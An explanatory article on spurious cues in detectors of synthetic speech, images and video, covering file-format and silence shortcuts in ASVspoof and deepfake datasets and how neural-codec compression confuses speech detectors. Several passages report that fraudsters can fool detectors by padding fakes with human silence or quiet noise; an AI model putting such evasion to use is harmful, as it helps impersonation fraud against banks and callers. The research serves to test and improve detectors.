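# Spurious cues in detectors of AI-generated content and their consequences for provenance

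## What is a spurious cue, and why do detectors learn them?

A detector of AI-generated content is a program that infers from a file's content whether AI made it. Detectors exist for speech, images, video and text, and their users include banks screening callers and teachers checking suspicious essays. Most detectors are trained classifiers. Developers give a learning algorithm many real and many generated items, and the algorithm finds a rule that separates them. This rule may have nothing to do with AI. For example, if all the real photographs in a collection are JPEG files and all the generated ones are PNG files, a rule that recognises JPEG compression will sort the collection perfectly.

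A spurious cue is a property that separates real from generated items only because of how someone collected or processed the dataset. A decision rule that relies on a spurious cue is called a shortcut. For example, if the generated images in a dataset are PNGs and the real ones are JPEGs, a detector can learn to classify images by file format. It can then do very well on a benchmark but label an authentic photograph fake because its owner exported it as a PNG.

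### Detectors, watermarks and signed metadata

Two other methods help establish provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and how people or programs altered it. A watermark is a signal, usually imperceptible, that someone puts into content so that others can recognise its origin later. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of origin and edits attached to the file, as in the C2PA standard, which an industry coalition maintains. Both methods let software check for a known mark that someone added on purpose, whereas a detector has no agreed mark and must rely on whatever traces it can find.

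Deliberate marks have their own weaknesses, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). Software that reads imperceptible watermarks sometimes reports one that is absent or misses one that is present. A valid signature shows that the signer vouched for the metadata and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may have been wrong. Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads. Much of the content in circulation therefore carries no usable mark, so people turn to detectors instead.

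### From labelled examples to a verdict

Suppose a team builds a speech detector for a bank's telephone line. The team gathers bona fide speech (recorded from a human) and synthetic speech from several programs. It labels every recording and trains a neural network, adjusting the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The team doesn't specify which property of the sound the network should use. Developers often choose this approach deliberately, and NIST describes detectors that take in unprocessed content so that the network can learn the relevant features during training.

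The network gives each new recording a score, here from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning "more likely synthetic". The bank picks a threshold and treats any call that scores at or above it as fake. A false positive is an authentic item that the detector labels as AI-generated, and a missed fake is a generated item that it labels as real.

Say the team tests the detector on ten recordings. The five human ones score 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70, and the five synthetic ones score 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95.

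| Threshold | False positives | Missed fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive rate equals the rate of missed fakes, so here it is 20%. A detector that guesses has an EER of 50%. On a finite test set the two rates may never match exactly. The usual remedy, given in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025), is to average them at the threshold where they are closest.

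The other common measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Five human and five synthetic recordings make 25 pairs, and the synthetic recording has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. Chance is 0.5. (Many papers print AUC as a percentage.)

Both measures depend only on how the scores rank the recordings. If a different phone network halved every score, the order would stay the same, and so would the EER and the AUC. But all five synthetic voices would fall below 0.50, and the bank would let them through. Something similar happens with real detectors. In *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026), the threshold at the EER point was −1.38 after training on one dataset and 1.45 after training on another. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) therefore fixes the threshold on one labelled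 collection, applies it to another and counts both kinds of error there. This is closer to the bank's situation, because the bank has no labelled calls from which to choose the best threshold afterwards.

### Why detection invites shortcuts

Shortcuts are a general problem in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In one of its examples, a program detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the program could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone.

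Detectors are more prone than most classifiers to learning spurious cues because the evidence they are supposed to use is so faint. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) compare detection with object recognition in *BIAS-ID*, which presents a framework for measuring bias in image detectors. A good recogniser of cows still finds the cow after the picture is compressed or resized, because the cow is still visible. A generated image often looks just like a photograph, so a detector has to rely on low-level traces that people cannot perceive. Compression and resizing leave traces at that same level, and may erase the ones the detector needs. Curators cannot easily spot the problem by looking at the images. Ricker and colleagues had to drop one generator's images from their evaluation because the files, although saved as PNGs, turned out to be JPEGs.

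Real and generated items also tend to reach a dataset by different routes. A camera or microphone records the real ones, often years earlier and for another purpose, while a script saves the generated ones in bulk. Fake videos often start as real videos that a program alters and saves again, which adds a round of processing that the originals never had. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) examined file sizes in the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge dataset, which holds more than a million videos. Ranking the files by size alone gave an AUC of 70%, and dividing size by duration raised it to 91%. They could not establish the cause, and they did not test whether any detector picks up the difference from the picture or sound, so it is only a possible shortcut. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) mentions two others: the identity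 of the people in a video, which detectors may learn, and a brief opening silence, which can give away fake recordings.

A neural network can rely too heavily on a cue that is easy to extract, even when more reliable evidence is available. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on artificial data with two features. One agreed with the correct label 90% of the time. The other agreed only 85% of the time, but the researchers amplified it 64-fold in the input, which made it much easier to extract. The networks relied on the easy feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. In a version with pictures, a standard image network relied more on whichever object covered more pixels, even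 when that object predicted the label less reliably. Compression covers the whole image, so it plausibly has the same advantage over a faint generator trace, though the experiment did not test that.

### Artifact, cue and channel

The bank's detector could respond to at least three different things in a recording.

Many speech synthesisers end with a vocoder, which turns a description of the sound into a waveform and can leave small irregularities in the wave's phase. These irregularities are a generation artifact, a trace of the generating process itself, and the team wants the detector to use them.

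Loudness, by contrast, could be a spurious cue. Suppose the team's script scaled every synthetic file to the same peak level before saving it, while the volunteers' recordings kept whatever level their microphones gave. Peak level would then predict the label, but only because of that script.

The telephone line also passes all speech, from customers and fraudsters alike, through a codec, a method of compressing and restoring audio. This compression is a channel effect. It carries no information about who or what is speaking, but it can blur the vocoder's irregularities. If the training data contained no telephone speech, the bank also faces domain shift, a difference between training and test conditions that can lower accuracy even if the detector uses the right evidence. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026)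 draws much the same three-way distinction and formalises it in a graphical model.

Suppose the detector's EER was 2% in the laboratory but is 25% on the bank's calls. The detector may have learned the vocoder's irregularities, which the codec has blurred. Or it may have learned peak level, and the phone network evens out the volume of every call. Either could produce the same 25%, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the team should train on telephone speech. In the second, it has to remove the difference in level from its files, because the detector may never have learned much about synthesis.

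Ricker and colleagues produced this ambiguity on purpose by training one image detector on compressed real images and uncompressed fakes, and another on uncompressed real images and compressed fakes. When they compressed all the test images equally, as an ordinary robustness test does, the two detectors lost accuracy in very similar ways. But stronger compression shifted their scores in opposite directions, one towards classifying every image as real and the other towards classifying every image as fake.

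A better comparison changes one factor and keeps the others fixed, as *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) does for videos of talking heads. Detectors are often given real videos of one set of people and fake videos of another. The benchmark includes a test in which the real and fake videos show the same people. Detectors did worse on this test, and the drop persisted in an enlarged version with 378 real and 3,024 fake videos. The generator was unchanged, so an unfamiliar generator cannot explain the drop. The paper calls reliance on identity a plausible explanation, and the result seems to support no stronger conclusion.

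### Why ordinary testing misses the fault

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside a random part of the collection before training. If the bank's team did this, the synthetic files in both portions would have been levelled by the same script, and a detector that used only peak level would get an excellent score. Geirhos and colleagues show the same problem with a simple network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all solve the original task, so no test drawn from the same source can show which rule a network has learned.

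Testing on a second dataset helps only if that dataset lacks the same flaw. Astrid and Foteinopoulou fitted simple classifiers to file size and duration in the million-video collection, then applied them to another dataset, FakeAVCeleb, where the classifiers reached an AUC of about 85%. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that the method generalises. On a third dataset, DFDC, a classifier using file size alone scored 49.97%, which is chance level.

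More training data does not solve the problem if it has the same imbalance. If peak level agrees with the label in 95% of a thousand recordings, and the same script processes a million more, a rule based on peak level is still right 95% of the time, so training does not push the network to drop the rule. Rubio and colleagues observed this when they combined training data from two editions of ASVspoof, a series of public benchmarks for synthetic speech detection. Some differences between human and synthetic recordings, in pauses and in signal energy, grew in the combined set because the added recordings had similar asymmetries. More data helps when it breaks the link between cue and label, for example when the team adds human recordings levelled exactly as the synthetic ones were.

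### Evidence that is real and easy to remove

The distinction between an artifact and a spurious cue is not always clear. If the synthesis program in the bank's example, rather than the team's script, set every output to the same peak level, then peak level would be real evidence about that program. It would still help identify new recordings from the program, outside the dataset. But it would also be very easy to change, since a fraudster could alter the volume in any audio editor and the program's developers could alter the default in their next release.

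Researchers do not agree on what to call such a property. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that shortcut features still have no unified formal definition. Rubio and colleagues treat peak normalisation and unnatural pauses as suspect. The generating system does produce these features, but they are incidental choices that another system need not share. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies the word "shortcut" even to traces specific to one forgery method, which are real evidence of that method but fail to transfer to others.

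Whether peak level is a spurious cue probably depends on the detector's purpose. An investigator who asks whether a clip came from one particular version of a program can reasonably use that version's habitual peak level, along with other evidence. A bank has to detect speech from programs that do not exist yet, without flagging honest customers. Software also sets the peak level of plenty of human speech, such as podcasts, so a detector that relies on peak level would flag those speakers as synthetic.

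## Why could the length of a silence pass for evidence of synthetic speech?

The bank and its peak levels are hypothetical, but ASVspoof, the best-known public benchmark for detecting spoofed speech, had a real flaw of the same kind. The "ASV" stands for automatic speaker verification, software that checks whether a caller's voice matches the customer's. Attackers can try to fool that software with synthetic speech, with voice conversion (which makes one person's recorded speech sound like someone else), or with a replay attack (playing back a recording of the customer). For each edition, the organisers publish bona fide and spoofed recordings, and research teams build detectors to tell them apart. In the 2017 edition and both tasks of the 2019 edition, the two classes also differed in their silences.

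### Clicks, tones and zeros in 2017

The 2017 edition covered only replayed recordings, not AI-generated speech, but its detectors already relied on silence. In *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Chettri and Sturm noticed that genuine recordings opened with digital silence (samples with a value of exactly zero), while replayed ones did not. Their best detector had an EER of 14.82%. When they inserted a few opening frames from one genuine recording into the test files, the EER rose to 44.44%, close to guessing. When they instead cut the first 60 milliseconds from the test files, it rose only to 17.98%. The detector evidently used other cues and performed almost as well without the silence, but an attacker could override those cues by adding silence.

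The organisers released a corrected version 2.0. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, inspected every recording in its training and development sets and found more differences between bona fide and replayed recordings. In the training set, 36% of the bona fide recordings began with a click, against 2% of the replayed ones. Digital silence remained in 19% of the bona fide recordings and none of the replayed ones. A telephone keypad tone appeared in 46% of the replayed recordings and none of the bona fide ones. The tone was there because the people who made the replayed recordings had joined many utterances into one file with tones between them, played the file aloud, and used the tones to split the new recording back into utterances.

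Chettri and colleagues then edited the recordings and tested five trained detectors on them, keeping each detector's threshold fixed. Removing the keypad tone changed at most 2.2% of the decisions on the affected files. Removing the click made the most sensitive detector, a neural network, reject 23% of the evaluation recordings with a click that it had correctly accepted before. When the researchers added a 100-millisecond click to the start of replayed recordings, the same network accepted 4,909 more of the 12,008 in the evaluation set as genuine. The detectors hardly used the tone, although it was one of the features most unevenly split between the classes in the training data. Listing the differences between the classes therefore isn't enough to show which ones a detector relies on. Researchers have to alter them and check whether the detector's decisions change.

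The way a detector handles short recordings can make such cues stronger. The network in *Analysing the Predictions of a CNN-Based Replay Spoofing Detection System*, by Chettri, Mishra and colleagues, needed four seconds of input, so the researchers repeated shorter recordings until they filled the time, which could copy the opening into the end. They then estimated which tenth of the input mattered most to each verdict. For all 1,504 replayed training recordings that the network classified correctly with more than 70% confidence, it was either the first tenth or the last. (Padding short clips with zeros carries a similar risk, which Rubio and colleagues tested.)

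### A silence at the end in 2019

The 2019 edition had one task for replay and another for generated speech. Chettri, Stoller and colleagues entered both and described their systems in *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019). For replay, they trained the same network twice, once on the first four seconds of each recording and once on the last four. Training on the last four seconds worked far better, with an EER of 5.98% against 10.77%. This was odd, because playing speech through a loudspeaker and recording it again should affect the whole file.

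The team examined recordings that the network had classified confidently and found that the replayed ones tended to end in longer stretches of digital silence. Removing those stretches from the test files raised the EER from 5.98% to 19.8%. Removing them from the training files as well lowered it to 12.85%, so about half of the increase disappeared once the network was trained on recordings without the cue. The problem had not shown up on the organisers' evaluation set, where the network's EER was 5.75%. The team reported the problem to the organisers.

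### Why synthesisers leave silence out

In the task on generated speech, by contrast, the human recordings had more silence, for reasons that are reasonably clear. A text-to-speech program turns text into units of pronunciation, predicts acoustic features for those units, and passes the features to a vocoder. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* that these stages do not handle silence, especially at the beginning and end. The text contains no instruction to wait half a second before the first word. Developers also usually trim silence from a synthesiser's training recordings, because silences of arbitrary length add uncertainty to the training, according to Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*.

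A person takes a moment to start speaking after the recording begins, and that silence stays in the file unless someone cuts it. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) reports a median opening silence of 0.77 seconds for bona fide recordings in the 2019 evaluation set and 0.05 seconds for spoofed ones. Voice conversion is an exception among the spoofing methods because it starts from a human recording and usually keeps that recording's silences.

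Like the habitual peak level in the bank's example, the missing silence does come from the synthesiser, and it is just as easy to change. A fraudster can add half a second of room noise to a synthetic clip, and a customer who trims a voice message before sending it produces human speech with no silence at either end.

### What Müller and colleagues measured

In their first experiment, Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network on a single number for each recording, the duration of its opening silence in seconds. Its EER was 15.12% on the 2019 evaluation set and 31.09% on the development set. Detectors normally do worse on the evaluation set because it contains mostly unfamiliar spoofing methods, but this one did better because that set had more synthesisers whose output lacked silence. The same approach reached EERs of 19.93% and 17.42% on two tasks of the 2021 edition. These figures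 measure how well the duration of the silence predicts the labels, but they can't show that any ordinary detector uses it.

The second experiment therefore used an ordinary detector, RawNet2, which processes the raw waveform and was an official baseline for ASVspoof 2021. Its EER was 3.61% when trained on the original recordings and 15.50% when trained on recordings without their opening and closing silences. The network design was the same, so the comparison isolates what RawNet2 could learn without those silences in its training data. Elabid and Arar note that the description doesn't make clear whether Müller and colleagues also trimmed the test recordings. If they did, 15.50% measures how well RawNet2 can classify speech without those silences. If they didn't, the figure also includes the effect of testing on untrimmed recordings after training only on trimmed ones.

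The third experiment used a different network, an LSTM, which processes sound in sequence. The network was trained on the original recordings, and trimming only the test audio raised its EER from 7.35% to 35.32%. Because the trained network stayed the same, this comparison isolates how far a finished detector depends on the silence. Trimming also produces human recordings of a kind that was rare in the training data.

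Another of their runs helps to separate these two effects. When they trained and tested an LSTM on trimmed recordings, its EER was 27.28%. Retraining thus recovered about eight points of the loss, but the EER was still about twenty points higher than it had been with silence. Unfamiliar input therefore explains the smaller part of the loss. More worryingly, the LSTM learned little that could replace the silence, even when it was trained without it.

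Trimming a silence removes both its length and the sound inside it, so neither trimming experiment can separate their effects. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their models may draw on either. They also gave three detectors the duration as an extra input, saw no improvement, and presumed that the detectors could already extract it. That is plausible, but there might also have been no improvement if the detectors had been using the sound of the silence instead.

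### Can silence be real evidence?

Recorded silence usually contains room noise, traces of the microphone, breaths and the small sounds of lips parting. A synthesiser may imitate these badly, and Müller and colleagues accept that a detector can legitimately look for such failures. They object to silences that are systematically longer in one class.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the duration of silence from its content. They first measured silence as a share of each recording, including pauses between words, and used that share as a score. Then they trained a network, SENet, on altered recordings. In one version they blanked out the speech and kept the silences, and in another they kept the speech and replaced every silence with zeros, which preserves its length and position but destroys its content. The table gives the EERs on the 2019 evaluation set, with ranges over the individual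 spoofing methods.

| Information available | Ten text-to-speech methods | Three voice-conversion methods | All methods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of silence only | 0.2–7.9% | 46–47% | 18.2% |
| Silences only, speech blanked | 0.4–3.9% | 6–20% | 6.2% |
| Speech, with silences set to zero | 0.2–6.2% | 5–10% | 3.4% |
| Original recording | 0.1–1.8% | 1–3% | 1.1% |

The amount of silence is nearly enough to identify the text-to-speech methods in this collection but almost useless against voice conversion, as expected from the mechanism. The last two rows give the best test of whether the sound inside the silences matters, because the length and position of the silences stay the same. Removing that sound raises the error on voice conversion from 1–3% to 5–10%, so it does carry evidence that SENet can use.

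It is less certain how well that evidence transfers to new generators. When Zhang and colleagues set the silences to zero, the EER of a second detector, LCNN, fell from 6.76% to 4.66% on the evaluation set. They argue that LCNN had overfitted to the silences of the particular synthesisers in the training data. Zeroing the silences made SENet less accurate on the 2019 data but cut its EER from 45.09% to 13.15% on the older ASVspoof 2015 evaluation set, where a third detector, AASIST, barely changed. The noise between words can be a generation artifact and still be too specific to a few generators to help much in detecting speech from another.

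Zhang and colleagues also removed every silence, including pauses, from both training and test recordings. AASIST's EER rose from 1.59% to 21.0%. On speech from one method built on Tacotron 2, a high-quality synthesiser, the EER was 45.6%, little better than guessing. Some of the increase in errors may come from the editing itself, since cutting out pauses leaves abrupt joins in both human and synthetic speech.

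Attackers can easily exploit a detector's dependence on silence. Zhang and colleagues added opening and closing silences from human recordings to the fakes and left the human test recordings unchanged. SENet's EER rose from 1.14% to 23.05% and AASIST's from 1.59% to 15.88%. On the 2021 edition's deepfake data, SENet's EER rose from 22.95% to 72.67%, far worse than chance. The attacker doesn't need a human recording, because adding quiet white noise at both ends raised AASIST's EER to 12.59%.

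### A four-way test in 2026

Elabid and Arar repeated the trimming experiment with a newer kind of detector and a fuller design. They started from WavLM Base, a speech model that had learned general features from 960 hours of recordings. They left its weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. Each classifier came in two versions, one trained on the original ASVspoof 2019 recordings and one on recordings without opening and closing silence. They tested both versions on original and on trimmed audio. They did the same, without further training, on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures from publicly available sources. These are the EERs for layer 4:

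| Training audio | Test audio | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Original | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | Original | 5.37% | 16.93% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

On ASVspoof, trimming only the test audio raised the equal error rate (EER) of the version trained on untrimmed recordings by 6.3 percentage points in layer 4, the least affected layer, and by as much as 19.9 points in layer 1. The version trained on trimmed recordings serves as a control. Trimming its test audio changed its EER by 0.6 points in layer 4 and by at most 4.1 points in any layer, so trimmed speech isn't inherently that hard to judge. The larger rise must come mostly from what the other version learned from untrimmed recordings.

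The 5.99% in the last row is also far below the 27% for Müller's LSTM. WavLM's features apparently capture evidence in the speech that the older network missed. Some silence remains, though, because the trimming removes only opening and closing frames more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest one. A classifier that used only this leftover silence still had an EER of 33–36%. Stricter trimming increased the damage in layers 3 to 5 from 6–10 points to 11–19, but it may also have cut into quiet speech.

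The cue is reversed on In-the-Wild, where the median opening silence is zero for real recordings and 0.24 seconds for fakes. Classifiers trained only on ASVspoof silences had EERs of 49–58% there. Trimming the misleading silence from only the test audio hardly improved detectors that had learned the ASVspoof cue; the EER changed by at most 1.1 points in any layer.

Training on trimmed audio had more effect, but the effect varied by layer. In layers 3 to 5, the version trained on trimmed audio improved by 1.9 to 3.6 points when the test audio was trimmed too, but trimming only the training audio or only the test audio made no clear difference. In layers 6, 8 and 9, training on trimmed audio lowered the EER by 2.5 to 5.4 points even on the original recordings. The last two layers showed no clear benefit. With only 54 speakers in each class, each In-the-Wild EER is uncertain by about five points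 either way, so the exact pattern across layers deserves little weight.

Trimming every recording lowers layer 4's error on In-the-Wild from 18.26% to 15.08%, which is still ten times its original error on ASVspoof. Silence at the ends of recordings therefore seems to explain only a small part of why this detector does worse on recordings from outside the benchmark. Unfamiliar equipment, speakers and generators could account for much of the rest. Elabid and Arar didn't test a detector that also adjusts WavLM's own weights, which might behave differently.

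### Fakes that begin with silence

The reversed cue also appeared in collections of fake video. In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) examined FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, two widely used collections whose real videos come from YouTube clips of celebrities. Only the fakes began with 25–30 milliseconds of near-silence. Ranking the videos by the length of this silence alone gave an AUC above 98% on both collections.

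Smeu and colleagues suspect that the generated soundtrack was slightly shorter than the picture, but they could not confirm this without access to the production process. The silence does seem to come from the generated audio. In FakeAVCeleb, it perfectly separated real videos from those in which only the audio was fake, but the AUC fell to 62.4% when only the picture was fake. A detector that had learned from ASVspoof 2019 to treat missing silence as a sign of a fake would be applying the opposite of the rule that holds in FakeAVCeleb.

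| Collection | Where the silence differs | Class with more silence |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2017, replay | Start | Bona fide |
| ASVspoof 2019, replay | End | Replayed |
| ASVspoof 2019, generated speech | Start and end | Bona fide |
| In-the-Wild | Start | Fake |
| FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M | Start | Fake |

To test whether detectors relied on the opening silence, Smeu and colleagues trained them on the original videos and cut that silence from the test videos. On AV-Deepfake1M, the AUC of MDS, a detector that looks for mismatches between sound and picture, fell from 99.2% to 54.9%, and that of RawNet2 fell from 99.9% to 88.1%. On FakeAVCeleb, RawNet2 kept an AUC of 97.3%, which Smeu and colleagues attribute to evidence elsewhere in the soundtrack. But that evidence may just be the silence at the end of the file, which they did not trim and which gave an AUC above 99% on the same dataset.

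The proposed remedy, AVH-Align, trains only on real videos. Because it never sees a fake during training, it can't learn accidental differences between fakes and real videos, including ones nobody has noticed yet. Instead, it learns how sound and picture fit together. A pretrained model called AV-HuBERT first turns each moment of sound and each video frame into a list of numbers. A small network then scores how well a given sound matches a given frame. It is trained to score the true pairing above pairings of the same sound with neighbouring frames. After training, the detector treats a video whose sound and picture match poorly as a probable fake.

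Smeu and colleagues report that AVH-Align withstands the removal of the opening silence and outperforms other methods that don't use the silence. However, it assumes that fakes are worse synchronised than real videos. That assumption already fails for badly dubbed real films, and it could fail for fakes made by a good enough generator. Being unaffected by a shortcut also doesn't guarantee that a detector works. AVAD, an earlier method that also learned from real videos only, scored 52.9% on AV-Deepfake1M both with and without the silence.

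### How the ASVspoof organisers responded

For the 2021 edition, the organisers added to each of the three tasks a hidden subset of recordings with the non-speech intervals automatically removed. Detectors did worse on these recordings, especially against text-to-speech. In their paper on the results, *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the organisers agree with Müller and colleagues that a difference in the length of non-speech segments should not serve as a cue, but that the contents of those segments might be legitimate evidence.

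The hidden subsets measure the problem but do not remove it from the main test sets, where a network given only the length of the opening silence still reached EERs of 17–20%. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) includes these subsets as a check on detectors trained on newer data. A poor score on them should be interpreted with some care, because removing all non-speech also removes the breaths and room noise that a detector might reasonably use.

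*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer database of crowdsourced speech, with far more speakers than before, diverse acoustic conditions, and attacks that their creators had tuned against stand-in detectors. With this variety, one studio's recording habits should be less likely to mark all the human speech. Human and synthetic recordings may still differ in how much silence they contain, because a synthesiser that starts on the first word will do so however many people record the human speech. Anyone who trains on ASVspoof 5 should first compare the silences in the two classes, which takes a few lines of code.

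## Do speech detectors mistake compression for synthesis?

For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues put many of the test recordings, both human and synthetic, through codecs, including EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound. Some speech synthesisers also use EnCodec to generate speech. A detector that learns to recognise EnCodec's traces might catch their fakes, but it might also reject a real customer whose phone app compresses calls in the same way.

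### From sound to tokens and back

A codec has an encoder, which reduces a recording to fewer values, and a decoder, which rebuilds a waveform from them. Engineers designed both steps in conventional codecs such as MP3, AAC and Opus. An MP3 encoder splits the sound into short overlapping stretches, measures how strong each frequency is in each stretch, and rounds the results, more coarsely where listeners are unlikely to notice. The decoder reverses the calculation but can't recover what the rounding discarded. The resulting distortion depends on the codec and its settings (*ASVspoof 2021*).

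A neural codec learns both steps from recordings. Most work in three stages, which *CodecFake+* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes. An encoder network turns each brief frame of sound into a list of numbers. A quantiser compares that list with a codebook, a table of lists fixed during training, and keeps only the closest entry's position, called a token. A decoder network then looks up the entries for the tokens and generates a waveform from them.

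A single codebook gives crude sound, so EnCodec and another common codec, DAC, apply several in turn, each encoding the error left by the ones before. Suppose, for simplicity, that the encoder's output for a frame is the single number 7.3. If the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the quantiser picks 5, leaving an error of 2.3. If the second contains 0, 1 and 2, it picks 2, leaving an error of 0.3. A token from a codebook with 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so at 50 frames a second, one codebook needs 0.5 kilobits per second (kbps) and twelve need 6. For comparison, ASVspoof 5 used 45–256 kbps for MP3 and 1.5–24 kbps for EnCodec. At 0.5–6 kbps, the tokens leave out most of the waveform's fine detail, and the decoder fills it in from patterns it learned in training.

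Tokens also suit language models, which predict sequences of symbols. VALL-E, a text-to-speech system, takes a text and a short sample of someone's voice, predicts EnCodec tokens for that voice reading the text, and passes them to a decoder. If a phone app sends a real call through EnCodec, the same decoder produces the sound at the other end. A detector therefore can't use the decoder's traces to tell synthetic speech from a real call. Evidence of synthesis has to come from something else, such as an unnatural sequence of tokens.

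### Which label should compressed human speech get?

Detector developers need examples of codec-based fakes, but most codec-based synthesisers aren't public. *CodecFake* (2024) therefore passed human recordings through codecs and labelled this "resynthesised speech" fake, because it contains the same decoder traces as codec-based fakes. Chen and colleagues extended the method to 31 codecs and tested it on speech from 17 codec-based synthesisers. A detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an equal error rate (EER) of 18.9%. Training on resynthesised speech lowered this to 11.9% when they balanced the decoder types in the training set. When they sampled at random from all 31 codecs, the EER was 50%, so the method is sensitive to which codecs are used for training.

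Under this scheme, real speech counts as fake once a neural codec has compressed it. *HCFD* (2026), a healthcare benchmark, applies the scheme to recordings of patients. A detector trained on that data could learn to flag any patient whose clinic uses one of those codecs for its calls. ASVspoof 5 instead keeps the original label after compression. But a detector that often encounters EnCodec's traces in human speech may stop using them as evidence, and then miss fakes from VALL-E, which generates speech using EnCodec. Because the two labeling schemes conflict, Chen and colleagues left the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set out of their tests.

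*How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (Xiao, Lux and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodecDeepfakeDetection, a dataset built to measure the effect of each label. It contains human speech, fakes from six recent synthesisers, and human speech resynthesised with four codecs: EnCodec, Mimi, DAC and XCodec2. Each codec is also used by one of the synthesisers. The synthesisers that use EnCodec, Mimi and DAC appear in the training data, but Llasa, which uses XCodec2, appears only in the test data.

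Xiao and colleagues first trained detectors without any resynthesised speech. One of them, X-AASIST, had an EER of 10.7% when the human test recordings were uncompressed and 22.1% when they were resynthesised. They then trained it again, randomly replacing about half of the human recordings with versions resynthesised by one codec, which they labelled human in one run and fake in another. In testing, resynthesised human speech always counted as human. The table gives the resulting EERs, calculated from the changes reported in the paper. The rows for human speech use fakes from all six synthesisers, and the rows for a single synthesiser use uncompressed human speech.

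| Test | No resynthesised speech in training | Labelled human | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speech through EnCodec | 24.5% | 6.6% | 36.8% |
| Fakes from MARS5 (uses EnCodec) | 2.8% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Human speech through DAC | 17.8% | 8.5% | 28.2% |
| Fakes from S1-mini (uses DAC) | 5.5% | 3.1% | 10.3% |
| Human speech through Mimi | 31.0% | 13.2% | 36.5% |
| Fakes from CSM (uses Mimi) | 7.5% | 14.3% | 6.2% |
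| Human speech through XCodec2 | 10.9% | 10.0% | 14.3% |
| Fakes from Llasa (uses XCodec2) | 23.8% | 30.9% | 20.5% |

Labelling EnCodec and DAC output as human greatly reduced errors on compressed human speech and didn't make fakes that use the same codecs harder to detect. Labelling DAC output as fake made the detector worse even at recognising fakes from S1-mini. With Mimi, however, labelling the output as human nearly doubled the error on fakes from CSM.

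Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the codecs' purposes. EnCodec and DAC are meant to compress sound faithfully. Mimi was designed mainly for synthesis, so it probably discards details that synthesis doesn't need, making a human voice resemble a fake. They therefore recommend the human label for codecs built for compression and the fake label for those built for synthesis.

The second half of that advice seems weaker. Labelling Mimi's output fake improved detection of CSM by only 1.3 points, and a second detector, LWBN, got slightly worse. Labelling Mimi's output human cut X-AASIST's equal error rate over the whole test set from 20.4% to 10.8%. The fake label makes sense only if hardly anyone uses Mimi for real calls.

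### Seven codecs and three benchmarks

The detectors in CodecDeepfakeDetection were trained for the experiment. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) instead tested seven existing detectors, using weights released by their developers. Their dataset, ANC-Spoof, starts with 158,713 recordings from ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild and Fake-or-Real, another collection of human and synthetic speech. It adds a copy of every recording processed by each of seven neural codecs, and each copy keeps the original's label as human or fake.

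Three of the detectors had learned from resynthesised speech. One of these, XLS-R-2B, had an EER of 1.01% on the original Fake-or-Real recordings and an average of 51.2% on the compressed ones. The figure ranged from 29.2% with DAC to 64.8% with a codec called WavTokenizer. Averaging the detectors in each group gives a broader comparison:

| Benchmark | Trained on resynthesised speech: original → compressed | Other detectors: original → compressed |
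|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 1.6% → 25.8% | 1.5% → 7.5% |
| In-the-Wild | 4.5% → 30.0% | 31.1% → 33.8% |
| Fake-or-Real | 1.3% → 38.0% | 33.5% → 38.9% |

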